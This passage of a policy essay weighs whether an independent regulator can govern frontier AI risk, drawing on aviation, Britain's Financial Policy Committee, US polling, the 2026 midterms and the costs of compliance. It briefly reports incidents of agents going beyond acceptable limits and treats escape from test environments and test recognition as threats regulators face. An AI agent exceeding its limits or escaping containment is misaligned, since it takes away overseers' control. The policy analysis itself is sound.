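Supporters of an AI regulator can reply that aviation safety has the same statistical problem and that aviation regulators manage well. The computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Airbus claimed in its sales talk that its computer-controlled aircraft had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. By the rule of three, confirming that would take three billion flights without a failure, which nobody could complete before the aircraft entered service. Yet Strigini calls scheduled air travel, where an aircraft must be shown to be safe before it may operate, "remarkably safe".

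Aviation regulators combine design reviews, tests, backup systems and reports of near misses. Tsipursky argues in *AI near misses* that Australia should extend the near-miss reporting it uses in aviation and healthcare to AI. There would be many incidents to report, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands in which agents went beyond acceptable limits, according to Axios reporting cited in the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

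This is a strong reply, because it shows that people can reasonably trust a regulator whose exact target they cannot verify. But airlines fly similar aircraft for decades, crashes are hard to hide, and independent investigators recover the flight recorders. Investigators have learned from many accidents which faults lead to crashes, so a fall in those faults is evidence of safety. AI regulators lack such evidence. Nobody knows whether millions of agents will escape from tests for every one that causes a catastrophe, or whether the next escape will cause one.

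Better reporting would close part of the gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and checks that developers have fixed the faults. Some governments are moving in this direction. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Australia plans a new AI safety regulator and will consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

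With rules like these, legislators could compare each year the number of serious incidents that companies reported with the number that outsiders found first, measure how long each report took, and check whether the same fault had come back. They would easily see if a company had taken three months to tell Australia about a break-in and the regulator had done nothing about it.

Frontier AI safety fails this condition if the regulator's task is to keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated level. That is also the clearest goal Congress could write. Financial regulators have a similar difficulty with the resilience of banks. Congress could partly meet the condition by also requiring the regulator to find, investigate and correct incidents. Legislators could then identify a bad regulator within a few years, but they still couldn't confirm that a good one had kept the risk below the stated level.

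## What do financial stability committees show about delegating a goal that is hard to observe?

Many democracies have already given unelected officials a goal that is hard to observe: protecting the financial system as a whole rather than single firms. Regulation with this goal is called macroprudential policy. Governments expanded it after the 2008 crisis because supervising banks one at a time had not been enough. A bank that cuts its lending in a recession makes itself safer, but if every bank does the same, sound businesses run out of credit and fail, and the banks lose money on loans they have already made. A macroprudential regulator tries to make sure that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

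A financial stability committee succeeds by preventing crises, so its success is hard to observe. Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has had its legal powers since 2013, and Britain has had no systemic banking crisis in that time. This is weak evidence that the committee works, and a similar record would be weak evidence for an AI regulator. If the yearly chance of a crisis were 4% and the committee did nothing to reduce it, there would still be a 59% chance of thirteen years without one. Families who are refused a mortgage notice the harm immediately, which makes it much easier to see than the jobs saved by preventing a crisis. Politicians therefore have a reason to relax the rules during a boom, which is the commitment problem that Tucker thinks justifies independence.

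### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

The FPC is part of the Bank of England and has thirteen members. Six are Bank officials, including the governor, who chairs it. The others are the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five outsiders whom the chancellor appoints, and a Treasury official who may speak but not vote. By law, the chair must seek consensus, and members vote only if they cannot agree. Tucker prefers regular votes, and the FPC's records show disagreement less clearly than the Bank's votes on interest rates do.

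Parliament ranked the committee's objectives, as Tucker would want, and HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) sets them out. The primary objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. Subject to that, the FPC must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. But the law does not authorise it to do anything that would, "in its opinion", significantly damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth in the medium or long term. Parliament set no numerical target for stability, so the committee judges both how much is enough and when pursuing it would damage that capacity too much.

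The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) can require the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks, to use certain instruments. Parliament approves the list of instruments, which includes limits on mortgage lending and on banks' total borrowing. The FPC can also make recommendations to anyone. The two regulators may reject a recommendation, but must explain why in public. The FPC sets one requirement itself, the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can release in bad times so that banks keep lending.

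Every year the chancellor sends the committee a letter that states the government's economic policy and makes recommendations, but cannot order a particular capital requirement. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the FPC to be open about conflicts between its objectives, to weigh costs against benefits and to keep developing its published indicators of risk. The FPC sends a formal reply, as A&O Shearman's *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26* (2026) describes. It also publishes records of its meetings and, twice a year, a report on the risks it sees and what it is doing about them. Members of Parliament can therefore learn what the committee decided and why, which is more than most bank supervisors disclose.

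### How much capital should banks have?

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses first. Regulators measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 13% requirement needs £13 billion of capital.

In 2015 the FPC decided that Britain's large banks should together have Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, of around 14%. It reaffirmed the figure in 2019 and cut it to around 13% in December 2025. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that the committee looks for the range in which the benefits of capital most exceed its costs. More capital makes crises rarer and less costly, but it also raises banks' funding costs, so loans become more expensive and companies invest less.

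The table applies that method to invented figures, in which each extra point of capital costs the economy 0.08% of GDP a year and reduces the chance of a crisis by less than the previous point did.

| Capital requirement | Yearly chance of a crisis | Total yearly cost if a crisis costs half a year's GDP | Total yearly cost if it costs a full year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.50% of GDP | 1.00% of GDP |
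| 12% | 0.7% | 0.43% | 0.78% |
| 13% | 0.5% | **0.41%** | 0.66% |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.44% | **0.64%** |
| 15% | 0.35% | 0.50% | 0.67% |

The best capital requirement is 13% if a crisis costs half a year's output and 14% if it costs a full year's. Disagreement about how bad crises are can move the answer by one percentage point, as much as the FPC moved its benchmark in 2025. The calculation also weighs a rare disaster only by its average cost, so a voter who wanted extra insurance against another 2008 would choose a higher requirement.

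The FPC gave several reasons for the cut. Some banks had become less important to the system, and new international rules would measure risk better. Average risk weights had also fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016, so the old 14% benchmark now required about £60 billion less capital than it would have otherwise. The committee regards this as useful flexibility, since safer loans need less capital behind them. But the fall could also reflect banks learning, over a decade, which loans get low risk weights. Regulators guard against this with the leverage ratio, a cruder measure that ignores risk weights and is now the tighter constraint for three of the seven major banks.

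The committee itself says 13% is towards the lower end of the range likely to maximise long-run growth. John Vickers, who chaired the official commission on British banking after the crisis, argued in 2016 that the Bank's planned requirements were too low. Banks want requirements to be lower still. *UK Review of Bank Capital Requirements*, from the industry trade body AFME, argues that a reduction would support growth and make Britain more competitive.

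Successive chancellors have pushed in the same direction as the banks. In November 2024 Reeves's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* asked the FPC to find ways for finance to contribute more to growth without undermining stability. In October 2026 her successor, John Healey, welcomed the proposals so far and said he expected more. A month later the FPC backed a further cut in capital requirements. Reuters' *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders* puts the cut at 0.6 percentage points for the largest UK-focused banks and 0.3 points for major banks as a whole. Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026) reports that the overall requirement should fall from 13.1% to 12.8%. Together with earlier proposals, this would cut requirements by 0.5 points, enough for an extra £175 billion of lending.

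The committee then refused to go further. According to newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the lobby group UK Finance had proposed changes that could support £250 billion of new loans, compared with about £100 billion from the November step. The FPC argued in its record that deeper cuts would endanger long-term growth by leaving banks less able to absorb shocks. It also rejected the banks' suggestion to lower the normal level of the countercyclical buffer, now 2%.

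Independence seems to have worked here, since an elected government might have given in to pressure from banks. But the committee had also moved a long way towards what the chancellors wanted, and its published reasons cannot prove whether it moved because of evidence or pressure. Political influence is easier to see in monetary policy, where a chancellor who wants higher inflation has to change the 2% target in public. No elected official has ever stated how much financial stability Britain should have, so a chancellor who wants banks to hold less capital can say that he still supports stability.

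### Who pays for the mortgage limit?

In June 2014 the FPC recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. It presented the limit as insurance, because households with very large debts cut their spending sharply when interest rates rise or jobs disappear, which makes a recession worse for everybody.

Suppose a first-time buyer earns £40,000 and has saved a 10% deposit for a £220,000 flat. She needs a loan of £198,000, nearly five times her income, so she has to compete for one of the 15% of mortgages that the lender may make at high multiples of income. Someone on the same salary who sells a home and puts £100,000 towards the flat needs to borrow only three times their income, so the limit doesn't affect them. The limit is more likely to stop people without savings or equity, although the FPC did not set out to favour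 existing owners.

The economist José-Luis Peydró and three colleagues studied the 2014 limit using records of British mortgages. Lenders that the limit constrained made fewer high-ratio loans and charged more for them, and the effect was strongest on borrowers with low incomes. Other lenders lent more, but not to those borrowers. House prices then rose more slowly in the areas most affected. When the Brexit referendum weakened the housing market, house prices did better in those areas, and fewer low-income borrowers there defaulted. The policy seems to have protected some of the people it excluded, as well as the wider economy. Whether these benefits justify excluding those borrowers is a value judgment.

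In 2025 the FPC kept the 15% limit for the market as a whole but asked the regulators to let individual lenders exceed it. If two lenders of equal size make 15% and 5% of their loans at high ratios, the first can now go to 20%, which raises the overall share only from 10% to 12.5%. Reeves said the change would help thousands more people to buy homes. Healey went further, writing that the committee "should target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability". Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) notes that this recommendation concerns the direction of the committee's work and does not set a new limit. Still, Parliament created the committee to prevent crises, and an elected minister has now asked it to consider a particular group of voters.

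Tucker objects to across-the-board caps on borrowers for a different reason. He thinks they restrict people's freedom more than necessary, because less invasive tools exist, such as making banks hold more capital. The British limit is milder than the caps he has in mind, because each lender can still choose which borrowers get the large loans. He would let an independent committee act on debt that threatens the financial system. For debt that merely slows the economy, he would leave any powers with elected ministers, perhaps with public advice from the central bank.

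### Committees that can only advise

The United States chose a weaker arrangement in 2010, when Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members are mostly the heads of other agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The council can recommend that an agency tighten its rules, and the agency must comply or explain why it will not. But the council cannot set a capital requirement for the whole system.

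The US Financial Stability Oversight Council's strongest power is to designate a company that is not a bank as a threat to stability, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into serious trouble and had ignored the costs of designating it. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. When an agency must show in court how likely a rare event is, it can lose even if its concern is reasonable.

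Most countries are closer to the American model than to the British one. Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang compared arrangements in several dozen countries and found that governments had created many financial stability committees since the crisis but had given few of them binding powers. Most of the committees share information and coordinate agencies that keep their own policy tools.

In later work, Edge and Liang found that countries were more likely to use the countercyclical buffer if their committees had stronger governance and fewer member agencies. These countries' decisions also responded more to rapid credit growth. Use was more likely still where the committee or the finance ministry set the buffer directly. Since finance ministers are politicians, this is some evidence against the theory that elected politicians will always resist tightening. But the evidence is a correlation from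 a fairly calm period, and countries that worry more about crises may also build stronger committees. The findings are better evidence for giving someone clear responsibility than for giving it to officials whom voters cannot remove.

### Replacing "stability" with a stated level of resilience

Tucker accepts that "stability" is too vague a goal for an independent agency, and he knows of no objective for managing the credit cycle that outsiders could check. He proposes a standard of resilience, under which the financial system should be able to keep providing its core services through a shock of a given severity. Elected politicians would set or approve that severity, because a more resilient system may reduce economic growth. Regulators would then work out what the standard requires of banks.

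Politicians could express the standard as a limit on how often society should expect a crisis like 2008, for example no more than once in a century. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, in Money and Banking, credit this idea to Tucker. They themselves suggest GDP at risk, which measures how far output could fall in a bad but not extraordinary case. If a government chose 3%, the committee would have to tighten policy whenever it forecast more than a 5% chance that GDP would fall by more than 3% over the next year. Economists can update such a forecast every quarter, and one-in-twenty outcomes happen often enough to check it over several decades. A limit of one crisis a century is easier for voters to understand, but nobody could check within a lifetime whether it was being met.

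The obvious objection to both targets is that they depend on models. Officials who chose the model could meet the target by changing an assumption, and few legislators would notice. Politicians may also refuse to endorse a number, because doing so would mean admitting that some crises will happen. If they did choose one, they might pick a low standard during a boom, and the commitment problem would return when they set the goal. Parliament already struggles to check vaguer aims. Regulation Tomorrow reports a House of Lords committee's concern that ministers and Parliament cannot properly measure how well the two financial regulators support long-term growth.

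Stress tests make the resilience standard more concrete. The Bank of England writes a severe but plausible scenario, and the banks estimate what it would do to their loans, income and capital. The Bank then compares each bank's capital at the worst point with a minimum. In the 2025 test, banks as a group stayed well above the minimum, mostly because they started with more capital than the rules required. The Bank now runs its main test every other year instead of every year.

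A stress test covers only the shocks its designers thought of. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was not in that test, failed after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. In Britain, a sudden rise in government bond yields in September 2022 forced pension funds to sell bonds, which drove yields higher still. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Its Financial Policy Committee had examined these funds' borrowing in 2018 without making them safe. Afterwards the committee said that the funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Anyone can check whether the funds meet that standard, although the committee chose the number.

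Real shocks provide some evidence too. The FPC points out that banks kept lending during the pandemic, unlike in 2008. Wage subsidies and government guarantees on business loans probably explain much of that. The committee did learn that cutting the countercyclical buffer helped lending, but that banks were reluctant to use their other buffers even though regulators said they could.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

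Much of these committees' design would suit an AI regulator. A legislature could rank the regulator's objectives, ministers could update its remit every year in a public letter, and the regulator could have a short list of binding powers and a wider power to make recommendations that companies must follow or publicly reject. Tucker's resilience standard would also help. Instead of asking the regulator to prevent catastrophes, ministers could approve a list of shocks that developers' safeguards must survive, such as a month-long attack by ten skilled people or an AI agent's attempt to leave its test environment. Legislators could check whether each company had passed, which avoids some of the difficulty of judging a regulator by years without a catastrophe.

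Bank regulators use a leverage ratio as well as risk weights, which banks may learn to exploit. An AI regulator likewise should not rely entirely on tests that models may recognise. It could also set a crude limit that applies whatever the test results are, for example on which outside systems an agent may reach.

An AI regulator would have less evidence than the FPC for setting standards. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia counted 151 systemic banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2017. From that record, the FPC can roughly estimate how much safer each extra point of capital makes the system. AI has not caused a catastrophe, so an AI regulator could not make a similar estimate. It could find that a safeguard stopped 99% of attacks, but not how much that reduced the risk of a disaster, or whether 99.9% would be worth the extra cost.

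Banks' balance sheets also record losses on mortgages and bonds in pounds, so supervisors can add them together, and capital absorbs either one. No safeguard against AI risks is as general as capital. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons does not contain an agent that escapes, so the regulator would need a separate standard for each danger it could foresee.

Operational risk, which covers losses from events such as cyberattacks and internal fraud, is the part of finance that most resembles AI risk and the part that regulators measure least well. The Bank of England finds it difficult to decide how much capital banks need against it, because large losses are rare and data are scarce. Supervisors rely on past losses, imagined scenarios and judgment. They still aim to set most of these extra requirements high enough to give a bank a 99.9% chance of surviving a year's losses. AI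 regulators could also use scenarios and judgment, but they would have hardly any past losses to draw on.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC warns that more capable AI agents and freely downloadable models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to the financial system. The FPC can make banks prepare for an attack or an outage, but it does not regulate the companies that develop the models. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after their release. The AI Security Institute still needs a developer's permission to test a model, whereas British supervisors can demand a bank's accounts whenever they want to run a stress test.

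## Are public preferences about frontier AI risk settled?

Tucker would delegate a task only if public preferences about it are reasonably stable. Voters could agree on an aim, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, without agreeing on what to give up for it. Or they could agree on both for a few years, then elect a government that reverses the policy. Britain's inflation target is a useful benchmark for stability because it has stayed at 2% since 2003 under prime ministers from both main parties.

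### What Americans say they want

The best-known American finding comes from a nationally representative Gallup survey in spring 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was similar across parties, at 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

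Someone worried about identity theft and someone worried about engineered pandemics could both choose "safety and data security" in Gallup's poll, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. It also asked about "maintaining" rules when the federal government had almost none for frontier models.

More recent polls ask about particular dangers. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

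Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Voters who agree that AI needs safety rules may therefore disagree about what a regulator should work on. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, such disagreement is a reason to let politicians revise the regulator's mandate.

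Americans' general opinion of AI also fluctuates. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Support for rules seems steadier. The polling firm Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, although it changed the question.

People disagree more about who should make the rules. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to write them together, so some people chose both. For safety testing, 72% wanted independent experts to do it and 48% wanted the government to. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. An independent agency might appeal to these voters, but none of these polls asked whether officials should be able to defy a president.

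### What they would give up

Most polls that mention a downside to safety still find that the public prefers it by a wide margin. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll that offered a choice between careful development and faster breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to weigh caution against staying ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac asked about both slower development and losing the lead in innovation, and the Egyptian news site El Balad reports the result on losing the lead in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

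| Poll | Cost named in the question | Chose safety | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Less rapid progress against rivals like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Staying ahead in innovation | 81% | not reported |

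Public support for a policy can depend more on the alternative offered than on the policy's cost. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels. The institute favours safety rules, but its results are useful because it asked similar questions in several ways. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner and an AI company could therefore cite the same survey for opposite conclusions about whether the public wants a pause.

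Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight wordings of the question. The highest figure came from a wording in which the pro-regulation option mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the other option, which few people would choose, left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

Competition with China makes public preferences harder to read, because many voters want both safety and the lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, a wider gap than Gallup found on safety rules. Another 34% of adults called leadership somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 79% who told Gallup that having more advanced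 AI than other countries was important.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which most people wanted to slow AI down but also thought the country must develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough that it could lose some of it and stay ahead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when forced to choose, most voters in an April Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, but it gives no percentages for that question.

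People are less willing to stop AI altogether when specific benefits are mentioned. CBS News found that the hope of medical and scientific breakthroughs, along with competition, left very few people in favour of ending development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster. Those who want to stop and those who want to slow down agree on a direction, but the two policies differ greatly in practice.

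None of these poll questions specifies how much people would have to give up. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or ten years, and respondents don't have to consider that a cancer drug might arrive late or a pension fund might lose money. Voters who support a safety rule in a poll might change their minds if a regulator blocked a model they use at work.

Deliberative polls are meant to produce more considered answers by giving a random sample of people balanced information and time to debate before asking what they think. In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta, with about 1,500 people in four countries, on how chatbots should behave. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI policy in the EU. Neither group had to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, or what to give up to reduce it.

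### The 2026 midterms

Elections test public preferences more strictly than polls do, because voters have to weigh AI against every other issue. In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

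The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it is not clear evidence of a mandate to prevent AI catastrophes. Data centres can raise electricity bills, use a lot of water and spoil the view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having one in their own community, including most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Moving a data centre to another state would satisfy some of these voters without changing the risk from the models it runs.

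Still, the vote provides some weak evidence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards. That option also included job protections such as worker retraining, so fear of unemployment may explain part of the change. But at least some of the opposition seems to concern AI itself.

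Issues other than AI probably decided the 2026 midterms. *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, in which voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants stronger regulation, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest factor in the result.

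Members of the new Congress disagree about what to do, with proposals ranging from audits of AI companies to a pause in advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership against a challenger who wanted a joint committee on AI. Still, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has leaders from both parties.

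Any strong bill would also face a possible veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. Democrats need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks they could get them for an AI bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin guesses this would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, Congress may write the rules in a panic, when voters' views are probably least settled.

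### Policy reversals since 2023

Governments can act inconsistently even when voters' preferences are stable. The table counts cases since 2023 in which a government cancelled, postponed or failed to carry out an AI policy that it or its predecessor had announced.

| Government | Earlier policy | What happened | Did a new party take power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report safety tests | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Yes |
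| United States | A January 2025 rule would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries | Trump's officials dropped it in May 2025 | Yes |
| United States | Biden's export rules barred sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 | Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy them | Yes |
| United States | Trump's officials blocked sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in April 2025 | They agreed to allow them again in July 2025 | No |
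| European Union | The Commission proposed a law in 2022 on liability for harm from AI | It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal | No |
| European Union | The AI Act set dates for its duties on high-risk uses such as hiring | The EU postponed them | No |
| Britain | Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models | Labour has not passed them | No |

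The count includes four reversals in the United States, three of which followed a change of party. Three of the four also concern chips, where the dispute is more about trade and military advantage than catastrophe. The count leaves out changes that are harder to classify, such as the June 2026 intervention that took two models offline under a president who says he opposes binding rules. In November the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again, closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

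European policy has been steadier on general-purpose models, the part most relevant to frontier risk. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems but kept its rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. Those rules haven't yet been tested by a new Commission or Parliament that opposes them. Britain's broken promise looks more like delay than disagreement, since ministers never argued that the strongest models should go unregulated.

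The American reversals are weak evidence about voters. Trump revoked Biden's order a few months before four in five adults, including most Republicans, told Gallup they wanted the government to keep safety rules. Wiblin says government policy on AI and what voters say they want are "massively out of sync". That could mean voters' preferences are settled and politicians ignore them, or that voters do not yet care enough to punish politicians for it.

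### Is AI more like finance or the environment?

Tucker counts public preferences as settled on financial stability but not on environmental policy. AI looks like finance if we consider only the aim of preventing a catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and there's no obvious group of voters who would oppose that aim.

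But hardly anyone wants dirty air either. Voters disagree about environmental policy because cleaner air means higher costs and fewer jobs, so a fair comparison has to include what people would give up. People also disagree about how much to give up for financial stability. Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018 with some Democratic votes, and successive British chancellors have pressed for lower capital requirements. Tucker can still call the aim settled because neither side in these disputes proposed to abandon it.

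Regulating AI has more bipartisan support than environmental policy, but less of a track record than financial regulation. Republicans and Democrats differ most over competition with other countries and AI's environmental harm, both of which a strict regulator would have to weigh against speed. Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, writes that Congress and the president are "far from consensus" even on what the government's role should be. She proposes a bipartisan commission that would report within six months.

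Public preferences about frontier AI risk are not yet settled in the United States. Voters agree on the aim, but they have not had to give up anything significant for it, and the one federal safety rule for frontier models did not last through a change of president. These preferences are still closer to settled than those about environmental policy, and they could become settled if a safety rule that required voters to visibly give something up lasted through a change of party. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may be the first to be tested this way.

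## Who wins and who loses from frontier AI rules, and may a regulator decide it?

Slower AI would affect some people and companies more than others. A company that had to hold back a new model could lose billions of dollars, while somebody who never uses AI might lose nothing and end up safer. Under Tucker's conditions, an independent agency may not make big choices about who gains and who loses. Whether a frontier AI regulator could meet these conditions depends on how large the gains and losses are and how many of them its officials would have to decide.

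### What developers would pay

Audits and reports cost frontier developers little compared with what they spend on models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and one with continuous access for auditors several million dollars a year. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit only after a company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Three audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to that $1 billion.

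Compliance would take a larger share of a smaller developer's investment, because much of the cost is fixed. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models then under consideration in Brussels. A developer that invested €61 million in a model would pay about €820,000, or 1.34% of its investment, while one that invested €2 billion would pay about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were considering, so it may have had a reason to estimate low, but it also assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation, which push the estimate up.

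Legislators usually protect small developers with a threshold. An Illinois law passed this year requires outside audits from 2028, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

Official estimates of these costs deserve little trust. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about $33,000 per company at $100 an hour. Trade groups called the figure far too low, and an executive at a payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500. Even the highest guess is small for a company that spends billions, so the stakes are larger for rules that stop or delay a model.

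### Everyone else with something to lose

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot withdraw a model after release or see who is using it, whatever the developer's size. A rule requiring either would amount to a ban on open release. Universities and small firms that run such models on their own computers would lose, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of the release decision, assumes that users' benefits and opportunistic misuse both change at release. Under that assumption, a regulator who delays the misuse also delays the benefits.

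Chip and cloud companies have mostly escaped direct duties. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered companies that provide computing, but the laws California and New York later passed bind only developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. Suppliers would still lose sales if developers trained less. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post, assumes that a pause would at first cut spending on training by 90%, partly offset by cheaper computing for existing models. It also predicts interest rates of 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% with no AI regulation. That forecast assumes very fast economic growth without a pause, which few economists expect. If a pause did lower interest rates, though, it would help people about to take out a mortgage and hurt savers.

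Businesses that only use, host or build on other companies' models fall outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Laws that regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, cost them more. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites a German government estimate that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's law could add up to 17% to development costs. Rules for frontier developers spare these businesses the paperwork but may delay their access to better models.

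Rules that delay new models would make a programmer who works with AI wait longer for better tools, but would let someone whose job the next model could do keep that job longer. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out unemployment, so a verifier could count the wages that employers save as a benefit and ignore the loss to the workers who used to earn them.

Consumers probably receive most of the value so far. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was $11.40, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total, which was $172 billion a year across 115 million users. A July update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the value per user had fallen slightly while the number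 of users grew. In separate remarks, Collis estimated that consumers received about 93% of the American gains in 2024, though he compared their gains only with AI companies' revenue and left out the gains to businesses that use the tools.

People in other countries share the benefits and the risks but have no vote. The American intervention in June took two models away from users worldwide. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which favours British regulation of frontier AI, warns that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. A country without a leading developer may therefore have little control over the models or the rules.

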